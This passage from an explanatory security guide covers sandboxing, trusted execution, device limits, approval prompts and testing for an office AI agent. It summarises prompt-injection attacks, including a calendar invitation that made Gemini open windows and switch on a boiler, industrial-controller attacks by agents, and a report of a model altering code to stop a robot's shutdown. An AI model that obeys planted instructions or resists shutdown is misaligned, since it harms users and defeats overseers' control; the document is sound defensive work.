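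NVIDIA tested this by having agents try to get permission to write to a protected code repository. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports ten sessions of 30 minutes and two of two hours. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and mistakenly approved one proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository.

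The result supports putting a fixed check behind an AI reviewer, but the test was small and NVIDIA ran it on its own product. If the sessions were independent and equally difficult, attackers with a 22 per cent chance of succeeding in each one would still fail in all 12 about 5 per cent of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

Sentry runs on a data processing unit, a separate processor that handles a server's network traffic. In one of NVIDIA's server designs, the agent's requests to its model must pass through that processor, so Sentry can monitor them and cut the agent off even if it has taken over the main computer. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) notes that Sentry needs supported hardware. For now that means NVIDIA's own servers, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch*.

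The office can't use Sentry, but it can apply the same idea with a router that lets the agent's computer contact only a few addresses. The router would keep enforcing that limit even if the sandbox failed.

OpenShell runs on ordinary PC and Arm processors, so the office could use it. However, in its guide to running OpenShell with a local model, NVIDIA tells people to use a fresh device or virtual machine with no personal data or sensitive credentials. The owner should follow that advice whichever sandbox the office chooses.

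### How isolation fails

A sandbox can have flaws of its own. Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* describes a flaw that the security firm Noma Labs found in Claude Code's desktop app. Anthropic rated the flaw 8.7 out of 10 for severity. The app shows web pages in a preview pane with three layers of protection, but large files took a different path through the software that skipped the layer that blocks scripts. A malicious page in a downloaded project could then read the developer's keys and send them to an attacker without a new permission request.

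Anthropic's first fix closed one route to the files, and the researchers found another. Version 1.30096.1 closes both. The design protected the usual path without making every other path go through the same checks. CertiK found the same kind of error in OpenClaw's child sessions.

One of the attacks in MITRE's study ran commands outside OpenClaw's sandbox. A sandbox offers little protection if whoever controls the agent can also switch the sandbox off, so its settings should be stored where neither the agent nor its control panel can change them.

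Stronger isolation makes escape harder, but it may still have flaws. One reason Microsoft gives for offering micro-VMs is research showing that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes.

An agent can also cause harm without escaping its sandbox if a program outside trusts something the agent produced, as with hooks. In an office, this could be accounting software that imports every file in a folder, or a spreadsheet that runs macros when someone opens it. A virtual machine doesn't help if the owner copies a file out and opens it on the main computer. The owner therefore has to list the programs that read the agent's output, as well as what the agent can reach.

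Stolen data can also leave through permitted addresses. A rule that allows a file-sharing service normally allows every account on it, including an attacker's. In tests by Pirch and colleagues, NemoClaw's network filter stopped the agent from opening arbitrary web pages, but the agent could still message strangers through its permitted chat service. An address list can't limit which accounts or recipients the agent reaches, but a credential broker can allow only the owner's account, and a policy engine can restrict the recipients.

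### The office's sandbox

The office agent has no terminal and installs no public skills, so it has little reason to run code from strangers. A separate account with kernel restrictions is enough to start with, and a small computer can support this setup. If the owner later adds a public skill or a tool that opens attachments, that skill or tool should run in a virtual machine, because an attacker could have written the code or files it handles.

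The policy engine, credential broker and proxy run outside the sandbox under a second account. I'll call them the checkpoint. The agent can use these folders:

| Location | Agent's access |
|---|---|
| Working folder for the current message | Read and write, until the harness deletes it |
| Drop folder for new invoices | Write |
| Program files and standing instructions | Read only |
| Policy, credentials and logs | None |
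| Payroll, client files, the main invoice folder and everything else | None |

The agent writes to a separate drop folder because permission to write in a folder often includes permission to change the files already in it. A short script outside the sandbox moves each new invoice to the main folder. Because the script acts on the agent's output, it should accept only ordinary files of the expected type, give them new names, and never open or overwrite anything.

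The sandbox allows one network connection, to the checkpoint, which can contact only the mail server, the calendar service and the model provider. If the agent could connect to the mail server directly, code in the sandbox could send mail without the policy engine checking the recipient. The sandbox also blocks connections to the rest of the office network and to other programs on the same computer. ClawJacked showed why local connections need limits too, so the checkpoint should require a secret from the harness before it accepts a request.

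These limits change the reach calculation. Let P be everything the sandbox permits, and replace the main invoice folder in G, the owner's grants, with the drop folder. Then:

R₀ = G ∩ P

Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ (C(Rₙ) ∩ P)

The agent's reach falls from 20 entries to four: the drop folder, the mailbox, the calendar and the model service. The door lock is not among them because the owner has deleted the permission for it. A key to the backup server would no longer extend the agent's reach, since the agent couldn't connect to the server. These limits last only as long as the sandbox works, so the owner should still remove the key.

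The owner also has to decide what happens after the agent is blocked. A kernel usually returns only a short error, such as "permission denied". If the sandbox hides a folder, the error may be "file not found", and the model could wrongly tell a client that a document doesn't exist. The harness should turn these errors into a clear instruction for the model to stop, and put the original email in a folder for staff.

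| What the agent tries | What the model receives | What the owner sees |
|---|---|---|
| Open the payroll folder | "This folder is outside your task. Stop and report." | "The agent tried to open Payroll while answering an appointment email. It was refused." |
| Contact an unknown website | "This address is not permitted. Stop and report." | The address, the email that started the session, and no button to allow it |
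| Change its standing instructions | Nothing, because the harness ends the session | An immediate alert, with the agent paused until someone has checked it |
| Save an invoice when the drop folder is full | "The invoice was not saved. Stop and report." | "An invoice from this supplier needs filing by hand." |

The client sees none of these messages. If the agent stops at three in the morning, no one answers the email until the office opens.

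## Protect the device and whatever it controls

The office's sandbox works only while the computer's own operating system is running. A thief can take out the disk and read the payroll folder on another machine, because that machine doesn't enforce the office's permissions. Cloud servers are kept in guarded buildings, but an edge device may be a computer on a reception desk or a camera on an outside wall.

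A small edge device may also lack the memory or processor features needed for strong isolation. Its maker may stop issuing updates years before anyone replaces it. Some devices also control physical equipment, so a bad command can unlock a door or overheat a tank.

### When someone can touch the computer

An encrypted disk can't be read without a key, so a computer that runs day and night needs a way to get the key after a power cut. The owner can set it to wait for a password, which keeps the agent off until someone arrives to type it. Or a security chip on the board can release the key automatically, which lets the agent restart by itself. But a thief who takes the whole computer also gets the chip, so the disk will unlock and only the login screen will protect the files. The office should use the password, since appointment mail can wait until morning.

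The credential broker runs on the same computer as the agent, so anyone who steals the computer also takes the office's real credentials. The owner should revoke them all from another machine, even if the disk is encrypted. The inventory lists where to revoke each credential, so the owner needs a copy stored somewhere else. Keeping the computer in a locked cupboard and disabling startup from USB drives make it harder for a visitor to tamper with it in a few minutes.

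### Protecting the host and protecting the agent

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the processor that shields code and data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. It protects the agent, its model and its secrets from the host, whereas a sandbox protects the host from the agent. Malware that takes over the operating system can stop a program in a TEE but can't read the program's memory.

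A TEE can also produce an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the software it started. A company can check the attestation before it sends the device a secret. Like SPIFFE's identity checks, an attestation can't detect prompt injection.

| Event in the office | Sandbox | TEE |
|---|---|---|
| The agent obeys a hidden instruction and tries to contact a stranger's website | Blocks it | No effect |
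| Malware with administrator rights tries to copy the agent's keys from memory | No effect | Blocks it |
| The agent accepts a false appointment, as its rules allow | No effect | No effect |
| A thief connects probes to the memory chips | No effect | Depends on the hardware |

If the TEE is a protected virtual machine, it also keeps the agent away from the host's files, as any virtual machine does. But it doesn't limit what the agent does with the accounts and connections its owner gives it, so the office would still need its policy engine and egress control.

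### AgenTEE: an agent in several protected machines

Older TEEs on phones and small boards, such as Arm's TrustZone, suit small services from the device's maker, like face recognition at login, but their limited memory makes them a poor fit for agents. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). CCA can create protected virtual machines, called realms, as long as the device has enough memory. The hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time but can't read what is inside a realm. Firmware of about 27,000 lines enforces this restriction, so nobody has to trust the hypervisor's 300,000 lines to do so.

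AgenTEE splits an agent across realms as follows:

1. The device starts separate realms for the agent's software, the model and each outside application, using publicly available software images.
2. Each realm connects to the company that supplies its component and sends an attestation.
3. If the attestation shows the expected software, the company sends its secrets, such as the model's weights or the agent's standing instructions.
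4. The realms check one another's attestations and set up shared memory that the operating system and hypervisor can't read.
5. An ordinary app passes the user's requests to the agent's realm, without access to the internal state of the agent or the model.

AgenTEE assumes that the companies trust neither one another nor the device's operating system, but that everyone trusts Arm's hardware and firmware. Users have to trust their own device, because their requests pass through its ordinary software. AgenTEE does not cover physical attacks, so it does not claim to protect a stolen device. It also excludes side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing.

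No CCA hardware was on sale when Abdollahi and colleagues ran their tests, so they used a prototype on a Radxa Rock 5B, a small, inexpensive board. They ran two realms, one for the agent and one for a small model. AgenTEE took less than 5.15 per cent longer to answer a query than ordinary processes did. The model's part alone took at most 6.57 per cent longer.

The queries themselves were very slow, even without the protection. A chatbot using a one-billion-parameter Llama model took 278 seconds to answer without it and 290 with it. If the office agent needed four such responses to move a meeting, the client would wait more than 19 minutes, including about 47 seconds added by the protection. Abdollahi and colleagues expect current phone processors to be much faster, but caution that they can't predict exact speeds on future hardware from the prototype.

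AgenTEE is most useful when a supplier wants to run a valuable model on a device it doesn't control. The office uses a remote model, so it has no weights to protect. A realm could still hide the office's keys from malware.

### KNOX: protection in both directions

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) addresses testing before release, when a regulator needs evidence of what an agent did but the developer doesn't want to hand over the model. It uses a trusted execution environment (TEE) to hide the model from regulators and the server's operator, and confines the agent with a monitor and kernel restrictions.

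1. As in CaMeL, a planning model writes the expected sequence of tool calls before the agent reads any outside content.
2. KNOX turns the plan into a policy that also covers privacy law, conditions for stopping, and permitted system calls, which are requests that programs make to the kernel.
3. A second model carries out the task. The monitor compares each tool call it proposes with the next one in the plan and blocks any that differ.
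4. Kernel restrictions limit what code inside a tool can do, since the monitor can't see it.
5. KNOX links its records of every action and decision so that later changes are detectable, and the hardware signs a summary. Regulators can check the record without seeing the model.

In tests with simulated tools, the monitor blocked every tool call that departed from the plan. In 100 cases involving forbidden system calls, the monitor alone prevented 74 per cent, and adding the kernel restrictions prevented the rest. This is direct evidence that checking tool calls can't replace a sandbox. The privacy check was less reliable because it uses a language model as a judge. With one of the three agent models tested, the check caught only 81.8 per cent of forbidden disclosures.

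KNOX added less than 1 per cent to running time, excluding the overhead of the TEE itself, which was under 7 per cent in earlier benchmarks. The prototype used an Intel server processor and an NVIDIA H100, so it isn't an edge system, although Duddu and colleagues say the design could move to Arm CCA. KNOX too leaves out physical attacks, and its signed record doesn't directly prove that it installed the kernel restrictions for a particular request.

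The office couldn't use KNOX's exact plans for appointments, because the planner would have to predict the time of a booking before anyone had read the email that asks for it.

### Calendar invitations that opened windows

Neither kind of protection helps if an agent has permission to operate a boiler and someone tricks it into doing so. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrated this on Google's Gemini assistant with an attack that required only the victim's email address.

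The researchers sent a calendar invitation whose title contained instructions for Gemini to wait until the user typed something like "thanks" and then operate a device through Google Home. Gemini read the title when the user asked about upcoming meetings. In tests on the researchers' own accounts, the user's reply then triggered Gemini to open windows, switch on a boiler and control the lights.

Nassi and colleagues demonstrated 14 attacks and rated ten of them as high risk or worse. They rated opening the windows as critical, partly because a burglar could climb in, and attacks on the boiler and lights as high. Their own scoring system combines possible harm with how easy an attack is to carry out, but doesn't measure how often such attacks happen.

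The researchers reported the techniques to Google in February 2025. Google responded with more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and classifiers that look for prompt injection. It said it had deployed these to all users before the researchers published. Google's statement described the techniques as "theoretical", although the researchers had sent videos of all 14 working. Google tested the fixes internally, so its statement alone can't show how well they withstand new attacks.

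Some defences don't rely on a model to spot the attack. Google describes user confirmations and rules about chaining tools as deterministic defences governed by a central policy engine. Nassi and colleagues also suggest a countdown with a cancel button, and a button to reverse an action. These would work for a light, but if an agent opens a window and a burglar gets in, closing it again doesn't undo the harm.

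### Tests on robots and industrial controllers

Robots have similar weaknesses. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, found that prompt injection could make a robotic system do what an attacker wanted, and that an attack on one agent could spread to others through shared parts of their prompts. The Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* describes experiments in which robots refused openly violent orders but did hazardous things when researchers presented the request as film dialogue.

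A stop button can also fail if the agent can change the software behind it. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlled a robot dog with a shutdown button. In three of ten trials on the real robot, the model acted to prevent the shutdown, for example by changing the relevant code. A switch that cuts power to the motors would not depend on that code.

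*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents' ability to attack programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run pumps, heaters and other machinery. The tests used four commercial controllers connected to four simulated processes. Each agent had network access to a controller and a specified harm to cause, but had to work out how to communicate with the controller and which values to change.

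Agents from five model families kept a process in a harmful state for 30 seconds in 75 of 240 runs (31 per cent). They succeeded at least once with every combination of controller and process. In 98 runs, the agent never got a valid reading from the controller, often because the protocol was unfamiliar. In runs where the agent changed a value that affected the process, it succeeded 55 per cent of the time. Obscure protocols therefore slow attackers down, but controllers still need access control.

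The processes had safety logic, but it left gaps:

- In one tank, the harmful range began at 85 per cent full, but the automatic recovery didn't start until 90 per cent. Agents kept the tank in the harmful range in 25 of the 34 runs in which they changed a relevant value.
- In another, the recovery logic adjusted the inlet and drain when the tank was too full but left the heater as it was. The tank could therefore stay too full and too hot at once.

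Zhou and colleagues conclude that, where the stakes justify it, safety mechanisms should not depend on values an attacker can change through the same interface. In a comparison on three of the processes, they found that more detailed readings raised the success rate after a relevant change to 64.0 per cent, from 44.2 per cent. Permission to watch a process should therefore be separate from permission to control it. In the office, an agent with access to both the camera and the lock could open the door when reception is empty.

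These results don't measure the risk to a working factory, because the researchers deliberately made the controllers writable, gave the agents network access, and had no operators who could step in. They also didn't test the defences they recommend.

### Limits that belong in the device

Nine national agencies wrote CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) for operators of critical infrastructure. Their definition of operational technology includes physical access control, so much of the advice also applies to office doors. They conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They also recommend safe operating bounds and a way to return to conventional automation or manual control when the AI fails.

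The office owner has deleted the agent's permission to unlock the door. If the owner restores it, the lock's own controller should enforce limits that the agent can't change.

| Limit | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| The door locks again after five seconds | The agent leaves the door unlocked all night | Someone waiting outside can enter |
| The controller accepts four remote openings an hour | A faulty agent unlocks the door over and over | One wrong opening |
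| Remote opening works from nine to five, except from twelve to one | The burglar with the false 12:30 appointment gets in | The same burglar books for three o'clock |
| If the agent fails, the door stays locked from outside and the handle still works from inside | A crash lets strangers in or traps the staff | Visitors have to ring the bell |
| A switch at reception disconnects remote opening | Any remote command opens the door while the switch is off | Someone forgets to turn it off |

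The safe state depends on the device. A heater should usually switch off when its agent fails, but a fan that removes dangerous fumes may need to keep running. A door has to keep strangers out and let staff leave in a fire, so the inside handle should work without power or software.

The limits also affect how long the door can be open to strangers. If the controller allows r openings an hour for h hours, and each lasts s seconds, the longest the agent can keep the door unlocked in a day is:

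r × h × s = 4 × 7 × 5 = 140 seconds

Without limits, the agent could leave the door unlocked for all 86,400 seconds in a day. The limits cut that time by more than 99.8 per cent, but this figure overstates the benefit because a burglar needs to find the door unlocked only once. Rate limits are more useful for a device such as a heater, where the harm builds up over time.

The reception switch is the best of these limits because it can restrict remote opening to times when someone is there to see who comes in. A spring-loaded timer would turn the switch off after an hour if everyone forgot. The switch should physically break the connection that carries the unlock signal, because software with access to the lock's app could reverse a change made only in the app's settings.

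The other limits need similar protection. Someone should have to stand at the controller to change the permitted hours, and the controller should use its own clock, not the time the agent sends. An owner choosing a lock should check for these features, since a lock that accepts every command from its app leaves the agent's computer to enforce all the limits. Even with a good lock, the staff would have to confirm each booking.

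### Secure boot and updates

These limits work only if the device runs the software its owner thinks it does. Secure boot checks this when the device starts:

1. The processor runs a small program that the maker has fixed in the hardware.
2. That program checks the digital signature on the next piece of software and runs it only if the signature is valid.
3. Each piece checks the next in the same way until the operating system has started.

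Secure boot stops a visitor from replacing the operating system with an altered copy. It doesn't fix flaws in properly signed software, and it can accept an old version with a known flaw unless the device also blocks downgrades. The checks often end before the agent's own files load, so secure boot may not detect a change to the office's policy. Disk encryption and file permissions have to protect the policy.

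A lock can stay on a door long after its maker has stopped updating its software. The inventory should list when updates end for each device. After that date, the owner should disconnect the device from the network or replace it. An update can also reset settings, so someone should check after each update that the limits on the door lock are still in place.

### What makers must report in the EU

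Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected products to report severe security incidents and any flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the deadlines:

| Report | Exploited flaw | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
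| Full notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix becoming available | Within a month |

Makers file these reports on a single platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A national response team receives each report and passes it to the other countries where the product is available. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that makers have to enter each report through a web page, because the platform's first version can't accept reports directly from their software.

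The office is more likely to benefit from makers' separate duty to tell affected users, which covers products already on the market, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*. The owner should register the lock with an email address that someone reads.

A device can be unsafe even if there has been no warning. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that a newly discovered flaw doesn't have to be reported if there is no evidence that anyone has maliciously exploited it. A flaw found by researchers, such as ClawJacked, might therefore never reach the platform. According to Help Net Security, the reporting duty doesn't apply to what the Act calls stewards, organisations that support open-source software, until 11 December 2027.

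The deadlines also don't force a quick repair, since the 14 days for the final report start only when a fix or workaround is available. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says makers are responsible for handling vulnerabilities throughout a product's operational life. But most of the Act applies only from 11 December 2027, and products that reach the market before then are exempt from those rules unless someone substantially modifies them. The reporting duty covers a lock on sale today, but the other rules may not, so a buyer should first ask the maker how long it will provide updates.

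## Decide when a person must approve

The office's policy and sandbox refuse most dangerous requests without asking anyone. For a few actions, the right decision depends on something only a person knows, such as whether the visitor with a booking is a real client. In those cases, the harness can pause the agent and ask a person.

Human approval works best for actions that are rare, easy to understand and harmful if done wrong. If an agent asks once a week to send a document to the accountant, someone can read it before deciding. Nobody can give that much attention to hundreds of terminal commands a day, and most office staff couldn't understand them.

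### Consent fatigue

People who see too many requests start approving them without reading, which NIST calls consent fatigue. NIST compares this to an attack on login systems in which an attacker sends someone repeated login requests until they approve one without checking. An agent that asks too often can create the same habit without any attacker, because clicking "allow" keeps the work moving. The approval then no longer shows that anyone considered the action or accepted responsibility for it.

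Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But 62 per cent of users have at some point bypassed the prompts or told Claude Code not to ask again about terminal commands, which is stronger evidence of carelessness.

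Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle such requests. Of these, 47.7 per cent said they read them carefully, 33.6 per cent that they skim them, and 20.6 per cent that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overrate their own diligence, so the true figures may be worse.

### Do people notice a harmful request?

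Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with consent fatigue. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing these prompts with an automated check.

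People did better in an independent study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreach. They had only 18 prompts to read, all in plain language, which may explain much of the difference. Some of the overreach was mild, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88 per cent of these participants allowed.

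A person who relies on the agent's own account is in a weaker position. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 303 people worked with agents that the researchers had compromised. In one task, hidden text in a CV made the agent recommend the wrong candidate. When participants were warned only at the start, they noticed something odd in 8.6 per cent of cases. This rose to 20 per cent with a constant reminder and 25 per cent with an alert that interrupted the work. Technical experts did no better than other participants.

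Approval prompts often leave out what a person needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

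Better prompts help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of prompt by giving 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
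| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Only 20 people used each version, and the difference between the last two could be due to chance. Harmful requests are also far rarer in real work, so reviewers there would probably be less alert.

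### Four ways to ask

**Approving each action** gives a person the most chances to stop harm, but also the most prompts to answer. A sandbox can reduce the number of prompts, because the agent needs to ask only before going beyond the sandbox's limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84 per cent in the company's own use. If an office started with 15,000 prompts a year, the same reduction would leave 2,400, or nearly ten per working day.

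NVIDIA rejects **approving once for a session** when an action would break the sandbox's rules: "Allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control." In NVIDIA's example, a user approves one legitimate change to `.zshrc`, a file of commands that run whenever a terminal opens. If the harness remembers that approval, a hostile instruction could later add malicious code to the file without a new prompt.

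Remembered approvals can also be hard to withdraw. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems and five commercial agents. In one of the commercial agents, Claude Cowork, they found no way within the app to revoke an old session's access to a folder, and reopening the session restored that access.

Frequent approval prompts can reduce safety as well as convenience. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that having to click every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster, and people who get tired of prompts may switch them all off. A narrow written rule, such as letting the agent save PDF invoices from one supplier without asking, avoids most of the interruptions. Like a remembered approval, the rule covers many later actions, but the owner has set its limits in advance.

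An "ask me" rule postpones the decision until the agent is about to act. Some of Yan's participants set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. They blocked less overreach than participants who were asked to approve every action. The groups weren't fully randomised, and the study doesn't show why the rule-setters approved so much. But an owner who can answer "always" or "never" in advance should do so, and keep "ask" for the few cases that depend on circumstances.

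**A person can approve a plan in advance.** Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of its plans but 3 per cent of its individual permission requests. They seem to read plans more closely, though they may reject many for being poor work rather than dangerous. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce consent fatigue. The harness still has to hold the agent to the plan, and a plan can't cover details the agent learns only later, such as the time a client asks for.

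**A second model can screen requests.** Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a system. Fixed rules let routine actions through. A model quickly checks the rest, then reviews any it flagged more carefully. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the content the agent has read. This makes it harder for a persuasive agent or a hostile web page to influence the decision.

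Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of Claude overstepping, it missed 17 per cent, usually because it wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. It also blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. At that rate, an agent that takes 15,000 ordinary actions a year would have 60 of them blocked. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

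If the second model only refers requests to a person, that person can still approve the wrong ones. In another of Yan's groups, a model correctly referred all seven kinds of overreach to the participants, who approved the overreach 46 per cent of the time. It can also be hard to tell that requests are being screened. Michael and Roesner set Claude's chatbot to "Needs approval" and found that it sometimes created an email draft without asking. An owner should test what such a setting does before relying on it.

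The evidence favours using a second model to screen a stream of commands and a careful person to make a single important decision. The office's fixed rules leave little for a model to screen except the wording of replies.

### When fewer prompts help

Suppose the office agent takes 15,000 actions a year, or 60 per working day, and 15 of them would be harmful. If staff review every action and catch half of the harmful ones, 7.5 get through. Now suppose that rules block nine of the 15, staff review three and catch 90 per cent of those, and three run without a prompt. Then 3.3 get through. The general formula is:

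L = u + r(1 − c)

Here L is the number of harmful actions that get through, u is the number that run without a prompt, r is the number that people review, and c is the share of reviewed harmful actions that people catch.

| Design | Blocked by rules | Reviewed | Share caught | Run without a prompt | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything | 0 | 15 | 50% | 0 | 7.5 |
| The same, with the catch rate from Anthropic's test | 0 | 15 | 13.6% | 0 | 13.0 |
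| Rules and a few prompts | 9 | 3 | 90% | 3 | 3.3 |
| The same, with the best catch rate from Hossain and colleagues | 9 | 3 | 75.8% | 3 | 3.7 |
| A few prompts and no rules | 0 | 3 | 90% | 12 | 12.3 |

The assumption that staff catch 90 per cent is optimistic, but it makes little difference because most of the protection comes from the rules. Without those rules, asking staff less often is worse than asking them about everything, even if they then catch only half.

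The total also counts every harm equally. Three wrong bookings a year are a nuisance, but deleting one set of client files could close the office. Fewer prompts therefore help only if something else limits what unreviewed actions can do. In the office, the sandbox keeps the agent away from client files, and the policy prevents it from replacing old invoices.

### Approval points for the office

In its guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate calls for human approval of high-stakes actions and for agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. For the office, this means three kinds of request to a person, two of which arise only if the owner gives the agent more work.

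| Action | What happens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Add or move one client's booking | The agent does it | Staff can correct a mistake |
| Save a new invoice | The agent does it | It can't replace or pay anything |
| Make more than ten calendar changes in a day | The harness asks | It could be a busy day or an attack |
| Send a document to the accountant, if the owner adds this task | The harness asks every time | Nobody can take the document back |
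| Let a booking open the front door, if the owner restores this permission | The harness asks every time | Staff can phone the client to check |
| Pay an invoice | A person does it | Someone has to check the bill and the bank details |
| Open payroll or change the policy | The policy engine refuses, with no option to approve | None of the agent's tasks needs it |

A request that arrives at three in the morning should wait, and the harness should refuse it if nobody answers by the end of the next working day. The harness should also pause the agent and alert the owner after five requests in a day. Otherwise a stranger could send 50 emails to trigger 50 prompts, much like the flood of login requests.

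### What the prompt has to say

Hossain and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, so a prompt reading "Send report.csv to the auditor?" gives the user no reason to refuse.

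If the office agent made the same mistake with the accountant, a useful prompt would look like this:

```
SEND A FILE TO THE ACCOUNTANT?

Your instruction:  "Send the accountant monthly totals only."
Action:            Email report.csv to Harlow Accounting
Consequence:       Harlow will receive 42 clients' names and
                   what each client paid.
Evidence:          The agent made this file from the full
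                   invoice list.  [Open file]  [See steps]
Undo:              Not possible after sending

[Send this once]  [Refuse]  [Refuse and stop the task]
```

The prompt quotes the owner's instruction so that nobody has to remember it, and describes the consequence in terms a person without technical training can judge. The harness should take the facts from its own records, because a hijacked agent could falsely describe the file as "monthly totals". If the harness can't determine what went into the file, the prompt should state that. The approval should cover only this file and this recipient, and a change to either should trigger a new prompt.

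A person can refuse in two ways because, as Salerno and colleagues point out, rejecting one action is different from rejecting the whole approach. If the person rejects only the action, the agent might try to send the same data in another file.

Even a clear prompt can be wrong. Hossain and colleagues built software to trace where files came from. It recognised 107 of 120 harmful actions, missed seven and was inconclusive on six. The owner should therefore open the file before approving the email.

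## Test the limits, keep records and withdraw access

Any of the office's limits could fail without anyone noticing. If the owner mistyped a folder name in the policy, or an update switched off the sandbox, the agent would still answer mail as usual. The owner should therefore try to break each limit before connecting the agent to real clients, and again after every significant change.

### A test the office can run

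In his SC Media column, Ziv Karliner recommends testing what an agent does when something blocks its task, a tool fails or it reads untrusted content meant to redirect it. He also tells testers to confirm that a control stopped each attempted violation. If the model ignores a hostile email, the policy engine never receives a forbidden request, so the test doesn't check whether the engine would block one. The tester therefore also has to send forbidden tool calls through the harness by hand, as if the model had obeyed the email.

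The office can run the test one evening on the real computer, using the real policy and sandbox but a test mailbox, a test calendar and invented clients.

1. The owner makes up two keys that open nothing, each with a random string that appears nowhere else. One goes in the payroll folder, which the agent shouldn't be able to open. The other goes in the working folder, which it can read, to test whether data can get out.
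2. The agent does its ordinary tasks, to show that the limits don't block them.
3. The owner fills the drop folder so that the agent can't save an invoice, then makes the calendar tool return an error. Each time, the agent should stop and report, without looking for another way in.
4. The tester sends emails and invoices with hidden instructions to find both keys and send them out, then makes the same tool calls by hand.
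5. The agent starts moving a booking. After it has read the free times, the owner removes the calendar permission from the policy, and the next call should fail. The owner then restores the permission and repeats the test by revoking the token at the calendar service.
6. The owner stops the agent in the middle of a task and checks that nothing restarts it.

The tester should look for the results outside the agent.

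| Limit | Direct test | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| File access | A program in the sandbox tries to open the payroll key | The program's output, and a search for the key's string |
| Outgoing connections | The program tries to contact a web server the owner controls, without using the proxy | That server's log |
| Email recipients | The harness proposes a message to a second address | The second inbox and the mail server's log |
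| Calendar changes | The harness proposes moving another client's booking | The calendar service's history |
| Revoked token | Another computer tries the old token | The calendar service's response |

The key in the working folder may well reach the attacker. The office's policy lets the agent write anything in its reply to the sender, so a model that follows the hidden instruction can copy the key into that reply. The owner can accept this as long as the folder holds only the current message and its attachments. If someone later puts a client list there, the attacker could get it the same way.

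A broken test can look like a pass, so the owner should check that the test can detect a failure. With only made-up data on the computer, the owner should loosen one limit on purpose and confirm that the key turns up where the tester would look for it.

An AI model can help write the attacks used to test the controls. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends testing with both people and AI systems, but using AI systems only where an action outside their task couldn't harm anything critical.

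### Two commercial agents that failed

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two that their team at IBM Research carried out on unnamed commercial agents in 2025.

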